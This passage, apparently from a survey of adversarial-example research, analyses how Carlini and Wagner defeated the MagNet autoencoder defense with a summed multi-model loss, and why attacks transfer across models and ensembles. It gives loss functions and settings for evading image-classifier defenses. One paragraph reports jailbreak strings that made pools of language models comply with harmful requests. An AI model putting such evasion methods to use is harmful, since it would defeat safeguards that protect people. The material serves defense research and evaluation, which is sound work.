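This works because the three reformers agree on ordinary images, so all three place the border between "light" and "dark" at (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker who moves toward that point crosses all three borders at once. Real images have thousands of pixel values, and there may not be a single direction that does this. The example shows only that an attack on the whole pool can be easy even when minimal attacks rarely transfer from one reformer to another.

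Evidence from real networks was available at the time. In the same 2016 paper, Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five ImageNet classifiers at once and used the fifth to check whether the examples transferred. None of the four classified any example correctly, and the fifth classified between 0% and 6% of them correctly, depending on which network was left out. The changes averaged about 17 brightness levels, compared with about 23 in the attacks on single networks, and the examples transferred better. The five networks had several different designs, whereas MagNet's eight autoencoders shared one design and were used with the same classifier.

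Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, were harder to transfer. Examples made on a single network produced the chosen label on another at most 4% of the time. Joint attacks on four networks raised the rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. Diversity therefore gave some protection against targeted attacks, but Meng and Chen tested MagNet on untargeted attacks, the kind for which the joint attack nearly always succeeded.

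He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied the same question for defenses made of several parts. Their paper appeared in June, a month after the first version of MagNet. One of the defenses they attacked, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's output for an image with its outputs for two simplified versions. One version has fewer brightness levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few. The designers of feature squeezing expected each simplification to catch attacks that the other missed.

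He and colleagues first attacked each part separately on MNIST. Reducing brightness to pure black and white raised the average L2 distance needed for an attack from 1.38 to 3.86, while smoothing alone lowered it slightly, to 1.29. Fooling the combined detector was not much harder than fooling the black-and-white step alone. Similarly, when they combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently, fooling the combination took only slightly more distortion than fooling its strongest member.

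An attacker must fool all the parts of such a defense at once, just as MagNet's argument requires of an attacker on the pool. This was feasible in these cases, but the attackers knew every parameter and the combinations were small, so the results don't rule out that a pool of hundreds would behave differently. They do show that a defender can't assume, without testing, that an attacker will fail because they must fool every part.

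Meng and Chen never tested a joint attack, and made every adversarial example in the experiment on a single autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner later ran a successful joint attack against MagNet. The MagNet paper's general caveat, that the good results might only reflect weak attacks, applies especially here, because the attack Meng and Chen used is strong against a single network but was not designed for a pool. They call the experiment a proof of concept and suggest more autoencoders, different architectures and different training settings as future work.

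### The comparison with ciphers

The idea of a random choice comes from cryptography. Meng and Chen write that a good cipher gets its security from the diversity of its keys, as long as the attacker can do no better than try every key and there are too many to try. They treat the autoencoder as a kind of key. These are the right two conditions to check, but MagNet's pool of autoencoders meets neither.

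A random choice among eight autoencoders provides three bits of randomness, since 2³ = 8. Even a pool of a million would provide only about 20 bits, while a common key length for ciphers is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the user. With MagNet, the defender has to train and store twice as many autoencoders to double the attacker's work per step.

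The comparison looks better if the secret weights are the key, because an autoencoder has too many possible sets of weights for an attacker to try them all. But the condition that there is no better attack fails, because an attacker doesn't need the defender's exact weights if others are good enough. Decrypting a message with a key that is wrong in a single bit should produce apparent nonsense, with no hint of how close the key was. In contrast, an adversarial example made by attacking a different autoencoder works on the defender's about 7% of the time, even at κ = 0 and with no effort to make it transfer. An attacker can also combine the gradients of several autoencoders to find changes that work on many.

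Autoencoders resemble one another because they all have to do the same job, whereas cipher keys can be any strings of bits and need have nothing in common. An autoencoder is useful to MagNet only if it copies ordinary images well enough for the classifier to label them correctly, and every autoencoder in the pool sits in front of the same classifier, whose parameters the attacker knows. Meng and Chen acknowledge part of this when they note that a larger α, which makes the autoencoders more diverse, also increases their reconstruction error, so they copy ordinary images less reliably.

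## The attack that fooled the whole pool

Meng and Chen presented MagNet at a conference in Dallas that ended on November 3, 2017. The same month, Carlini and Wagner published a short paper describing an attack on it. The attack targeted many autoencoders at once and left the detectors in place, and the attacker had no access to the defender's parameters.

### Training copies of the defense

The attacker trains autoencoders according to MagNet's recipe, searches for an image that gets past all of them, and sends it to the defender, whose autoencoders have different parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders for the attacker, to use as reformers and detectors, and another 16 for the defender. The attack needs no feedback from the defender's system.

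Carlini and Wagner trained the MNIST autoencoders with Meng and Chen's published code. That code did not include the CIFAR-10 defense or classifier, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both from the description in the MagNet paper.

Both parts of the method come from Carlini and Wagner's earlier study of ten detectors. To attack defenses with secret parameters, they trained a substitute in the same way on different images, then tested whether its adversarial examples also fooled the original. They also found a way to attack a randomized defense proposed by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. That detector runs a classifier many times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run, and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much.

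The first attack on this detector combined the variation and the classifier's logits in a single function, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner thought this was because the variation was computed from probabilities instead of logits, which left the attack without a good value for the constant c. Their second attack fixed several random dropout settings, treated each as a separate network, and added up the usual losses. An image that all these networks assign to the target class will probably get the same label under a new random setting, so the predictions hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attack on MagNet uses the same kind of sum, with autoencoders in place of dropout settings.

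### The loss function

The attack looks for the image x′ that makes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image x, as in the standard Carlini–Wagner attack. The second term contains the classifier loss,

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

where Rⱼ is the attacker's j-th reformer, Z gives the target classifier's logits and t is the class the attacker wants. Each term in the sum is the standard attack's hinge loss, computed after one reformer has rewritten the image, so it stops falling once the target class leads by κ. With a single reformer, this is the white-box attack on MagNet's reformer. With 32 reformers, the sum reaches its lowest value, −32κ, only if the target class leads by at least κ after every one of them.

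The third term contains the detector loss,

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

where Dⱼ(x′) is the score that the attacker's j-th detector gives the image and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. A detector that rejects the image adds the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold, and a detector that accepts it adds nothing. The sum is zero only when every detector accepts the image, which is also MagNet's condition for letting it through.

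The weights c and d set how much the label and the detectors count relative to the distance. The two losses need separate weights because their scales differ. ℓ_c measures logits, while ℓ_d measures reconstruction errors and, on CIFAR-10, divergences between probabilities. Carlini and Wagner chose both weights together by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range a value could lie in.

This extra sum lets the attack handle the detectors that Meng and Chen had to leave out of their gray-box test, because gradients can pass back through everything that produces a detector's score: an autoencoder, some arithmetic and, in some cases, the classifier.

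### An example with three reformers

The two-pixel images from earlier sections show how the summed loss works. The attacker starts from the "light" image (0.6, 0.6), wants the label "dark", and has three local reformers. The first leaves the pixels a and b unchanged, the second sets both to their average, and the third sets both to 2a − b. The classifier's score, 3a − b − 1, serves as the "light" logit minus the "dark" logit. Since these scores are small, let κ = 0.1.

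The table shows gradient descent on the classifier loss alone. The middle columns show how far "light" leads "dark" after each reformer, and a negative number means the label is "dark".

| Image | Plain copy | Average | 2a − b | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.600, 0.600) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| (0.533, 0.617) | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| (0.506, 0.617) | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
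| (0.394, 0.506) | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.30 |

At first all three reformers contribute to the gradient, and together they lower a four times as fast as they raise b. In the second row, the lead after the 2a − b reformer has reached −0.1. From then on, this reformer adds a constant −0.1 to the loss and doesn't affect the direction. The plain copy reaches the same point in the third row.

The summed loss is already negative there, but the averaging reformer still restores the label "light". Only this reformer's loss still contributes a gradient, so the descent now lowers both pixels equally until "dark" leads by 0.1 after this reformer too.

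Without the floor at −κ, the attack could keep lowering the sum by widening its lead on the two reformers it had already fooled. It would continue in the first direction and would not give "dark" a lead of 0.1 after averaging until it reached (0.2, 0.7), which is 0.412 from the original. With the floor, the last image in the table is 0.226 away.

The pixels in the last row differ by 0.11, so a detector that measures this difference with a threshold of 0.05 would reject the image. The other two terms, the detector loss and the distance term, both pull the pixels together, and the search ends at (0.45, 0.45). This image is 0.212 from the original, and "dark" leads by exactly 0.1 after each of the three reformers.

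Suppose the defender's reformer, which is not one of these three, averages the pixels and brightens every image by 0.03. It turns (0.45, 0.45) into (0.48, 0.48), which the classifier still labels "dark". With κ = 0, the attack would have stopped at (0.5, 0.5), and the reformer would have turned that into (0.53, 0.53), which is "light". The margin lets the attack tolerate some difference between the local reformers and the defender's.

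### Settings

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. Each step passes the image through each of 32 reformers and then the classifier, so each pair of weights tried takes 320,000 such passes, plus the computation for the detectors. An ordinary research computer can do this, though it is a lot of computation for one small image.

The attack also left a safety margin for getting past the detectors. The attacker set each local detector's threshold to reject 1% of ordinary validation images, whereas the defender's detectors rejected only 0.1%. With 5,000 validation images, the local threshold lies near the 50th-largest score and the defender's near the fifth-largest. An image that passes the stricter local detectors can therefore score somewhat higher on the defender's and still get through.

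Meng and Chen used the 0.1% rate for MNIST. Their divergence detectors for CIFAR-10 already had a rate of 1%, so if Carlini and Wagner kept that rate when they rebuilt the defense, their local divergence detectors were no stricter than the defender's.

### Results

They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and picked a wrong target class at random for each image.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distortion, undefended | Mean L2 distortion, MagNet | Increase |
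|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

They also printed a grid of examples in which they tried to turn an image of each class into every other class. Every CIFAR-10 attack in the grid worked. On MNIST, the only failure was an attempt to make the classifier label a 7 as a 6.

In Meng and Chen's gray-box experiment, the examples could produce any wrong label, yet only about 7% worked on an autoencoder other than the one they were made to attack. Carlini and Wagner's examples almost always worked, even though they had to produce a chosen label, which is harder, and also get past detectors.

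A success rate of 99% also means that most of the examples must fool every reformer in the pool. Suppose the defender picks at random from 16 reformers and the attack fails 1% of the time on average. An example that fails on even one reformer has at least a one in 16 chance of failing, so at most 16% of the examples can do so, and at least 84% must fool all 16 reformers. Meng and Chen had assumed that an attacker could not feasibly do this even with the pool's parameters, but Carlini and Wagner's attacker did it without them.

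#### The small margin

A margin of 1 is small compared with those in Meng and Chen's tests, where MagNet stopped most examples from an unaware attacker with κ as high as 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. A larger margin alone therefore can't explain why the new attack succeeded.

Where the attack requires the margin matters more than its size. In the earlier tests, the wrong class had to lead by the margin κ only on the raw image, before the reformer changed it, and a larger κ made the image easier to detect. The new attack requires a lead of only 1, but after each of 32 reformers, and it penalizes any change that a detector would flag. Carlini and Wagner didn't run the attack at κ = 0, so their results don't show how much the small margin contributed.

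#### What MagNet cost the attacker

Carlini and Wagner describe the increase in distortion as slight. They say that MagNet and two other defenses in the paper each add about 30%, though their own figures for MagNet come to 37% and 50%. The 50% increase is on CIFAR-10, where the distortion was very small to begin with. The root-mean-square change per pixel value rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 brightness levels out of 255.

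In their study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice an attack on MNIST at a distortion of about 3.8, well above the 2.25 needed to fool MagNet. On CIFAR-10 they found a distortion of 1.1 still imperceptible, and fooling MagNet took less than half of that.

Both of those larger figures come from attacks on other defenses. The CIFAR-10 figure is for the dropout detector, which raised the distortion on that dataset about fivefold. On MNIST, it raised the distortion by 80%, from 2.05 to 3.68. The comparison with MagNet is rough because the tests used different classifiers. Still, dropout increased the distortion an attacker needed by more than MagNet did on both datasets, even though the attacker facing dropout had the network's parameters and the one facing MagNet lacked the defense's parameters.

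The increase in distortion for MagNet combines the effects of secrecy, the reformers, the detectors, the margin and the stricter local thresholds, because Carlini and Wagner compare the attack only with one on an unprotected classifier. To find out how much of it came from hiding the parameters, they would have needed a white-box attack on the same copy of MagNet. They hadn't searched for good settings and expected better ones to reduce the distortion, so the figures are an upper limit on the distortion an attacker needs.

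### What the experiment left open

Carlini and Wagner tested only one configuration of the attack. They didn't vary the attacker's or the defender's number of autoencoders, the autoencoders' design, the margin or the local thresholds. The attack might have worked with four local copies instead of 32, and it might have needed more distortion against a pool of 200 than against a pool of 16. Meng and Chen had argued that a larger and more varied pool makes attacks harder, but this experiment doesn't show how quickly the difficulty grows, if it grows at all.

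It is also unclear whether Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's autoencoders with Meng and Chen's diversity term. Their paper describes a defender who trains several reformers and picks one at random, but it never mentions this term. Their public code started as a copy of the MagNet repository, but Meng and Chen's README doesn't resolve the question either. It describes a demonstration of the "black-box" defense and says the code files include the MagNet paper's other techniques, but doesn't show them in use.

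If Carlini and Wagner left the term out, they defeated a pool whose members differed only because training started from different random weights, and they didn't test the full MagNet proposal. The term probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, though, given the weaknesses described in the previous section, and an attacker who knows the training method could train the local copies with the same term.

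Meng and Chen's definition of a gray-box attack doesn't depend on joint training. They count a network retrained with the same settings as a different network, and they introduce joint training to make the networks differ more. An attack on separately trained autoencoders would still count against the basic idea.

It is also unclear how well the copied defense worked, because Carlini and Wagner don't report its accuracy on ordinary images or how well it stopped an unaware attacker. Lu and colleagues found that their own copy was weaker than the original, and Carlini and Wagner's may also have been. This concern is greatest for CIFAR-10, where they had no published code to work from. Lu and colleagues' copy still stopped most of an unaware attacker's Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST. If Carlini and Wagner's copy was about as strong, their attack still took it from stopping most attacks to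 stopping almost none.

### Did the attacker know too much?

Lu and colleagues object that this attack relies on "a much stronger threat model" than the one in their own tests, which assume an unaware attacker, because here the attacker has to know that MagNet uses autoencoders. They are right about the difference, but it doesn't excuse MagNet's failure, because Meng and Chen had promised protection against an attacker with exactly this knowledge.

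Carlini and Wagner's attack stayed within MagNet's threat model. Their attacker used the classifier's parameters and the recipe for the autoencoders, both of which MagNet's gray-box attacker has by definition. The attacker didn't have the parameters of the defender's autoencoders or know which autoencoder the defender would pick. The MagNet paper also sets no limit on distortion, so the attack couldn't have exceeded one.

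The attack used less knowledge than the gray-box attacker has in the slides from Meng and Chen's talk. That attacker knows all the possible defenses, so they could optimize directly against the pool's 16 autoencoders instead of relying on examples made on 32 other autoencoders to transfer.

A real attacker might know less, for example if a company kept its training images private. Carlini and Wagner didn't test this for MagNet, but they did test a similar case in their study of ten detectors. One of those detectors, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, is a small network that reads the classifier's internal values. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half and trained the defender's detector on one half and the attacker's copy on the other. The attacker knew the classifier.

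Of the low-confidence examples that evaded the attacker's copy, 84% also evaded the defender's detector. High-confidence examples raised the rate to 98%, but with 28% more distortion. In that case the attacker needed to know the kind of detector and have similar data, but did not need the same images.

Hiding MagNet's entire design wouldn't have made it safe either, since Lu and colleagues' elastic-net attack got past their copy of MagNet without using any knowledge of the defense. Attacks would be harder if the defender also hid the classifier's parameters, because the attacker would need a substitute for the classifier as well. MagNet doesn't rely on this, as its threat model assumes that every attacker knows the classifier.

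### Attacking a copy

Carlini and Wagner end their paper on MagNet by recommending that designers try white-box attacks adapted to a defense before claiming that it is robust. They advise designers who claim only gray-box security to attack a copy of the defense. Their results on MagNet show that an attacker who lacks the exact parameters can still do better than using adversarial examples made for an unprotected classifier.

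In their study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner explain when this test is worth running. If an attacker unaware of the defense succeeds, one who knows about it can use the same examples and doesn't need a copy. They reason that if a white-box attack fails, an attacker with less information will fail too. The test is therefore informative only when the unaware attacker fails and the white-box attacker succeeds, which was the case for MagNet in Meng and Chen's own results.

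In a checklist in their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues tell designers to choose a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible. For randomized defenses, they recommend attacking an ensemble of the random versions, as the sum over 32 reformers does.

Meng and Chen could have run this test with little extra work. They already had eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and the code to train them. They could have trained eight more from new random weights, made adversarial examples against all the new ones together, and tried these on the original eight. They lacked only an attack that worked on several networks at once, which they could have built by adding up losses they already knew how to compute.

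## Why one example fools many autoencoders

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples fooled autoencoders that the attacker had never seen, so the autoencoders in a MagNet pool must share weaknesses. They are trained on the same images for the same task, often have the same design, and feed the same classifier.

### What the autoencoders share

Training pushes the autoencoders toward the same function. The best possible denoiser depends on the data and the noise, but not on an autoencoder's starting weights, so the CIFAR-10 autoencoders become more alike as they get better at removing noise. Training on clean digits constrains the MNIST autoencoders less, but they all have to copy ordinary digits.

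Autoencoders that copy ordinary images correctly share part of their gradient. Suppose a small change t turns one ordinary image into another, for example by making a stroke slightly thicker. An autoencoder that copies both images correctly passes t on unchanged, so whichever autoencoder is in front, the classifier's score changes by about g · t, where g is the gradient of that score. Two good autoencoders can therefore differ only in how they treat changes that lead off the data manifold.

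The three reformers from the two-pixel example show this. The classifier's score is 3a − b − 1. Its gradient is (3, −1) behind the plain copy, (1, 1) behind the averaging reformer and (4, −2) behind the 2a − b reformer. The gradients differ, but each gradient's entries add up to 2, so lowering both pixels equally lowers all three scores at the same rate.

MagNet's detectors probably help the attacker find an example that fools many autoencoders. They reject images far from the manifold of normal images, so an attacker who includes the detectors in the loss has to search mostly along the manifold, where the autoencoders respond similarly.

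### Angle and margin in two linear models

Two linear models show what decides whether an example transfers. Let their scores be w₁ · x + b₁ and w₂ · x + b₂, and suppose each model labels x correctly as long as its score is positive. The distance from x to a model's border, d₁ or d₂, is the score divided by the length of w₁ or w₂. The shortest attack on model 1 moves straight against w₁. A step of length η in that direction lowers model 2's score by η‖w₂‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂. It therefore fools model 2 if

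η cos θ > d₂

To make model 1 wrong by a margin κ, an attacker needs a step of η = d₁ + κ/‖w₁‖. A larger margin lengthens the step, which can make up for a larger angle θ between the two models' gradients. If both borders are equally far away, an attack with κ = 0 stops at model 1's border and falls short of model 2's unless the gradients are parallel. To transfer, the step must be 25% longer when cos θ is 0.8, twice as long when cos θ is 0.5 and ten times as long when cos θ is 0.1. No step is long enough if cos θ is zero or negative.

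The two-pixel reformers follow this rule. The smallest attack on the plain copy has a length of 0.063. Its cosine with the 2a − b reformer's gradient is 0.99, and that reformer's border is only 0.045 away, so the attack transfers. Its cosine with the averaging reformer's gradient is 0.45, so its effective distance is 0.028. This is less than the 0.141 required, so the attack does not transfer to that reformer.

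Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a version of this rule for models that are almost equally accurate. They point out that models whose borders differ only by a parallel shift probably offer no protection, since the cosine between their gradients is 1. At κ = 0, the setting in Meng and Chen's transfer test, even models with similar gradients would rarely share adversarial examples.

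### Why different networks have similar borders

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models' gradients are aligned. An adversarial change points along a model's weights, they said, and models that learn the same task learn similar weights. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2016, Liu and colleagues studied five ImageNet classifiers and found that the cosines between different networks' gradients were close to zero for most images. Most of their untargeted examples still transferred, although under Goodfellow's explanation hardly any should have.

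To find out why, the researchers altered a photograph of an anemone fish along one network's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped where each of the five networks stopped giving the right label. The five borders nearly coincided, and all were closer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction. One photograph is limited evidence, but it shows that a gradient can be a poor guide to where the border lies. Networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change direction as the image changes.

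Directions with cosines "close to zero" can also overlap slightly. A 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look negligible but be far above chance.

A second explanation is that the images a network gets wrong form large connected regions that extend in many dimensions, and that the regions of different networks overlap. An image deep inside one network's region is then more likely to fool another network than an image near the edge. In Liu and colleagues' map, however, one network, VGG-16, had a small hole of wrong labels inside the area it otherwise got right, and the other four networks had no such hole. An attack that looks for the smallest change can end up in a hole like this and fail to fool the other networks. That may be why very small changes transferred poorly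 in their tests, and it could apply to Meng and Chen's minimal examples too.

The third explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't notice and an attacker can easily alter. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so altering one pattern fools many networks. MagNet's autoencoders all feed the same classifier, which relies on one set of fragile patterns. An autoencoder could protect the classifier by erasing these patterns, but the classifier also uses them to label ordinary images. The three explanations are compatible, since networks that rely on the same patterns would probably also have overlapping error regions and somewhat aligned gradients.

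### Attacking several models at once

The linear picture also gives the cost of fooling a whole pool. Suppose x is at distance d from the borders of n linear models, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, which is not negative. The shortest change that reaches all the borders moves against the sum of the gradients, each scaled to length 1, and has length

d · √( n / (1 + (n − 1)c) )

If the gradients are orthogonal (c = 0), fooling eight models takes 2.8 times the distance d needed to fool one, and fooling 32 takes 5.7 times. If c = 0.5, the multiples are 1.33 and 1.39, and they approach a limit of 1.41 as more models are added. If the gradients overlap at all (c > 0), the distance levels off at d/√c as the pool grows, although Meng and Chen expected a larger pool to be harder to fool.

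Carlini and Wagner's attack on 32 local reformers needed only 37% to 50% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier, even with the detectors in place. Real networks aren't linear, but increases this small suggest that the reformers' weaknesses were far from independent.

Liu and colleagues had introduced joint attacks the year before, to make examples transfer to networks the attacker didn't have. They used 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they averaged four networks' probabilities for the chosen label and altered the photograph to raise that average. A high average doesn't require every network to give the label, and the share of examples that produced it on any one attacked network ranged from 63% to 99%. The sum of losses that Carlini and Wagner used against MagNet is stricter, because it reaches its lowest value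 only for an image that fools every reformer.

Liu and colleagues also tried their images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose networks, training data and list of labels they didn't know. They judged that Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the targeted examples made on one network and 76% of those made on four. The share given a label close to the target label rose from 2% to 18%.

Attackers have since learned to use a single network to make examples that fool other networks much more often. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and on DiffPure, a defense that cleans images with a diffusion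 model before classification.

| Attack | Made on | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack with momentum | ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| The same attack | Four convolutional networks | 32.2% | 65.3% | 20.6% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 96.3% | 88.9% |

Using four networks instead of one more than doubled the success rate on both transformers. OPS did far better with one network, by combining many transformations of the image with random perturbations. The attacker made all of these images without using DiffPure, so a defense that rewrites its inputs can fail even when the attacker doesn't take it into account.

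Targeted attacks made on a single network rarely transferred in 2016, but they have improved too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to use, made targeted examples on a ResNet-50 that succeeded 80.5% of the time against VGG-16 and 41.5% against ViT. Targeted transfer to defended systems remains difficult, with L2T succeeding only 2.9% of the time against DiffPure and 0.2% against an adversarially trained network.

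The benchmark also supports the explanation based on shared patterns. An attack called BFA, which avoids features specific to the attacker's own network, had an average success rate of 71.6%, compared with 38.3% for the basic momentum attack. (Both averages include the network used to make the examples.)

### Combining defenses that differ by design

The autoencoders in a MagNet pool are near copies of one another, so a pool of truly different defenses might work better. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested this idea on three combinations of defenses against an attacker who knew every parameter.

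Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné combined 21 classifiers for MNIST. One "generalist" recognized all ten digits, and each of 20 "specialists" recognized only some. Each digit had two specialists. One learned the digits that attacks most often turned that digit into, and the other learned the rest. Abbasi and Gagné expected that no attack would fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once, so their disagreement would lower the system's confidence and reveal the attack.

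Every digit belongs to exactly one specialist in each pair, so an attacker aiming for a particular digit has to fool ten specialists and the generalist. He et al. attacked the summed losses of these 11 classifiers and succeeded on every image, with an average confidence above 99.97%. The average distortion was 3.87, only 6% more than the 3.65 needed to fool a single classifier with similar confidence. If the 11 classifiers had been linear with orthogonal gradients, the attack would have needed about 3.3 times the distance needed for one.

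Feature squeezing gave a larger gain on MNIST. Fooling the combined detector required a distortion of 4.76, 23% more than fooling the black-and-white step alone. On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination required a distortion of only 0.601, compared with 0.945 for reducing the colors alone. Adding a requirement shouldn't make an attack easier, so He and colleagues' attack on the color step was probably far from the best possible. Rounding colors blocks gradients, and they had used repeated random starts to get around this.

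He and colleagues combined three separately designed detectors, and evading all three raised the distortion on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18. To see why it rose so little, they made examples against each detector alone and tried them on the others. Examples made against Gong and colleagues' detector evaded Metzen and colleagues' 43% of the time, and the reverse rate was 51%. Both sets evaded the third and weakest detector, by Feinman and colleagues, more than 90% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that this transfer made the joint attack easier. But about half of the examples did not transfer between the two stronger detectors, and evading all three still added little distortion, so low transfer between pairs of defenses is weak evidence that a joint attack will be hard.

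### Training models to be different

Other researchers tried to build diversity into training. Most of this work concerns ensembles of classifiers that average their outputs, and the methods differ in what they try to make diverse. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, review five of them:

| Method | What differs between the models |
|---|---|
| ADP | The probabilities they give to the wrong classes |
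| GAL | The directions of their gradients |
| EMPIR | The very low numerical precision at which some of them compute |
| DVERGE | The fragile features they rely on |
| TRS | The directions of their gradients, with each model also kept smooth |

ADP is the closest to MagNet's diversity term because both compare outputs. But ADP's classifiers can disagree about the other classes while all preferring the correct one, whereas two autoencoders that disagree about a pixel can't both copy it correctly. GAL acts on the angle in the linear rule, which MagNet's term ignores. Still, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that different gradients at the training images don't guarantee different borders further away.

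In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP and EMPIR with attacks adapted to each defense. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Tramèr's group broke 13 defenses in all, and most of the designers had already tested their defenses against attackers who knew about them.

DVERGE and TRS address the causes of transfer more directly. DVERGE uses a form of adversarial training to give each model different fragile features. MagNet couldn't easily do this, because the fragile features belong to a classifier that it leaves unchanged. TRS (2021) adds a penalty for every pair of models to the usual classification loss, or 28 penalties for a pool of eight. In its theory, low transfer requires both different gradients and smooth models. Under the linear rule, smoothness might matter because a gradient that turns sharply is a poor guide to the border even a short distance from the image where it was measured.

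*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2024) later found that making the models in an ensemble smoother made each one more robust but also made adversarial examples transfer more easily between them. It measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. A lower constant means a smoother model.

This is consistent with *TRS*, which requires different gradients as well as smoothness, but it shows that smoothness alone can harm an ensemble and that a defender has to counteract the similarity it creates. LOTOS does this by comparing corresponding layers in each pair of models and pushing the directions that one layer amplifies most to be orthogonal to those that the other amplifies most (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*). This raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles under black-box attacks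 on CIFAR-10 by 6 percentage points. MagNet's denoising autoencoders may face the same trade-off, since learning to remove noise makes an autoencoder respond less to small changes but also pushes it toward the single best denoiser.

*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value. Accuracy was 34.7% for GAL, 36.1% for ADP, 39.1% for TRS and 44.3% for DVERGE. All the ensembles also used adversarial training, and the comparison doesn't include an ensemble without a diversity method, so the figures don't show how much diversity contributed.

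Li and colleagues then added their own penalty, which applies when an attack changes a model's output or the model makes errors on ordinary images. The penalty is heaviest for images on which the other models disagree. It raised GAL to 44.2%, ADP to 43.0% and TRS to 45.7%. Much of this gain may come from making each model steadier rather than making the models different from one another.

### Shared weaknesses across pools of models

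Transfer rates and joint attacks both concern a single altered input. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. A model counts as fooled if any of the inputs fools it. A low number means the models share weaknesses.

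They trained three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. The classifiers in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, much like separately trained MagNet autoencoders. The second pool also varied the training, and the third varied the architecture too. When each pixel could change by at most 0.05, fooling the pool with varied architectures took a substantially larger number of altered images than fooling either of the others. This supports Meng and Chen's suggestion of using different architectures.

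Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained all 20 classifiers in the most varied pool further on labels from a single network. An attacker now needed fewer altered images to fool 85% of the pool, although each classifier was about as hard to fool as before. The classifiers had picked up shared weaknesses from that network despite their different architectures.

The same pattern appeared in language models, where the attacks were strings of text that made a model comply with a harmful request. Compromising all eight models in a pool from five developers took 5.4 strings on average. That average fell to 4.1 after the models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from a Claude Opus model. A better search for attack strings might lower these counts.

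Diversity can work better for other kinds of model. Hsu and colleagues attacked the best of a large set of small decision trees and tested the altered inputs on the other trees, which were almost as accurate. The trees that disagreed most with the best one on ordinary data tended to resist the attack best. Hsu and colleagues report that the approach still helped when the attacker targeted several trees at once, partly because an input that fools many different trees doesn't always exist. A small tree uses only a few features, and another tree may not use the one the attacker changed. MagNet's autoencoders, by contrast, all process the whole image and pass it to the same classifier.

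## What random choice is worth when the attacker knows the pool

Suppose an attacker has every autoencoder in MagNet's pool and knows how likely the defender is to pick each one, but can't tell which one will process a given image. Any advantage the pool has over a single autoencoder known to the attacker then comes from the random choice. Researchers have studied this situation mostly with pools of classifiers. Their results apply to MagNet if we treat each reformer and the target classifier behind it as one model and ignore the detectors.

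### Expected accuracy

Let f₁, …, f_M be the models and αᵢ the probability that the defender picks model i. Dbouk and Shanbhag measure such a defense by its expected accuracy on an image x with the correct label y:

L(x, y) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1[fᵢ(x) = y]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The random choice must not depend on the image, or an attacker could influence it. The attacker searches within a distance limit for the altered image that minimizes L.

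If all M models are equally likely to be chosen and the attacker's best image fools k of them, the expected accuracy on that image is 1 − k/M. With eight models, that is 87.5% if the image fools one, 50% if it fools four, and zero if it fools all eight. An attack on one model at a time, like the one behind MagNet's 81%, doesn't search for the image that fools the most models.

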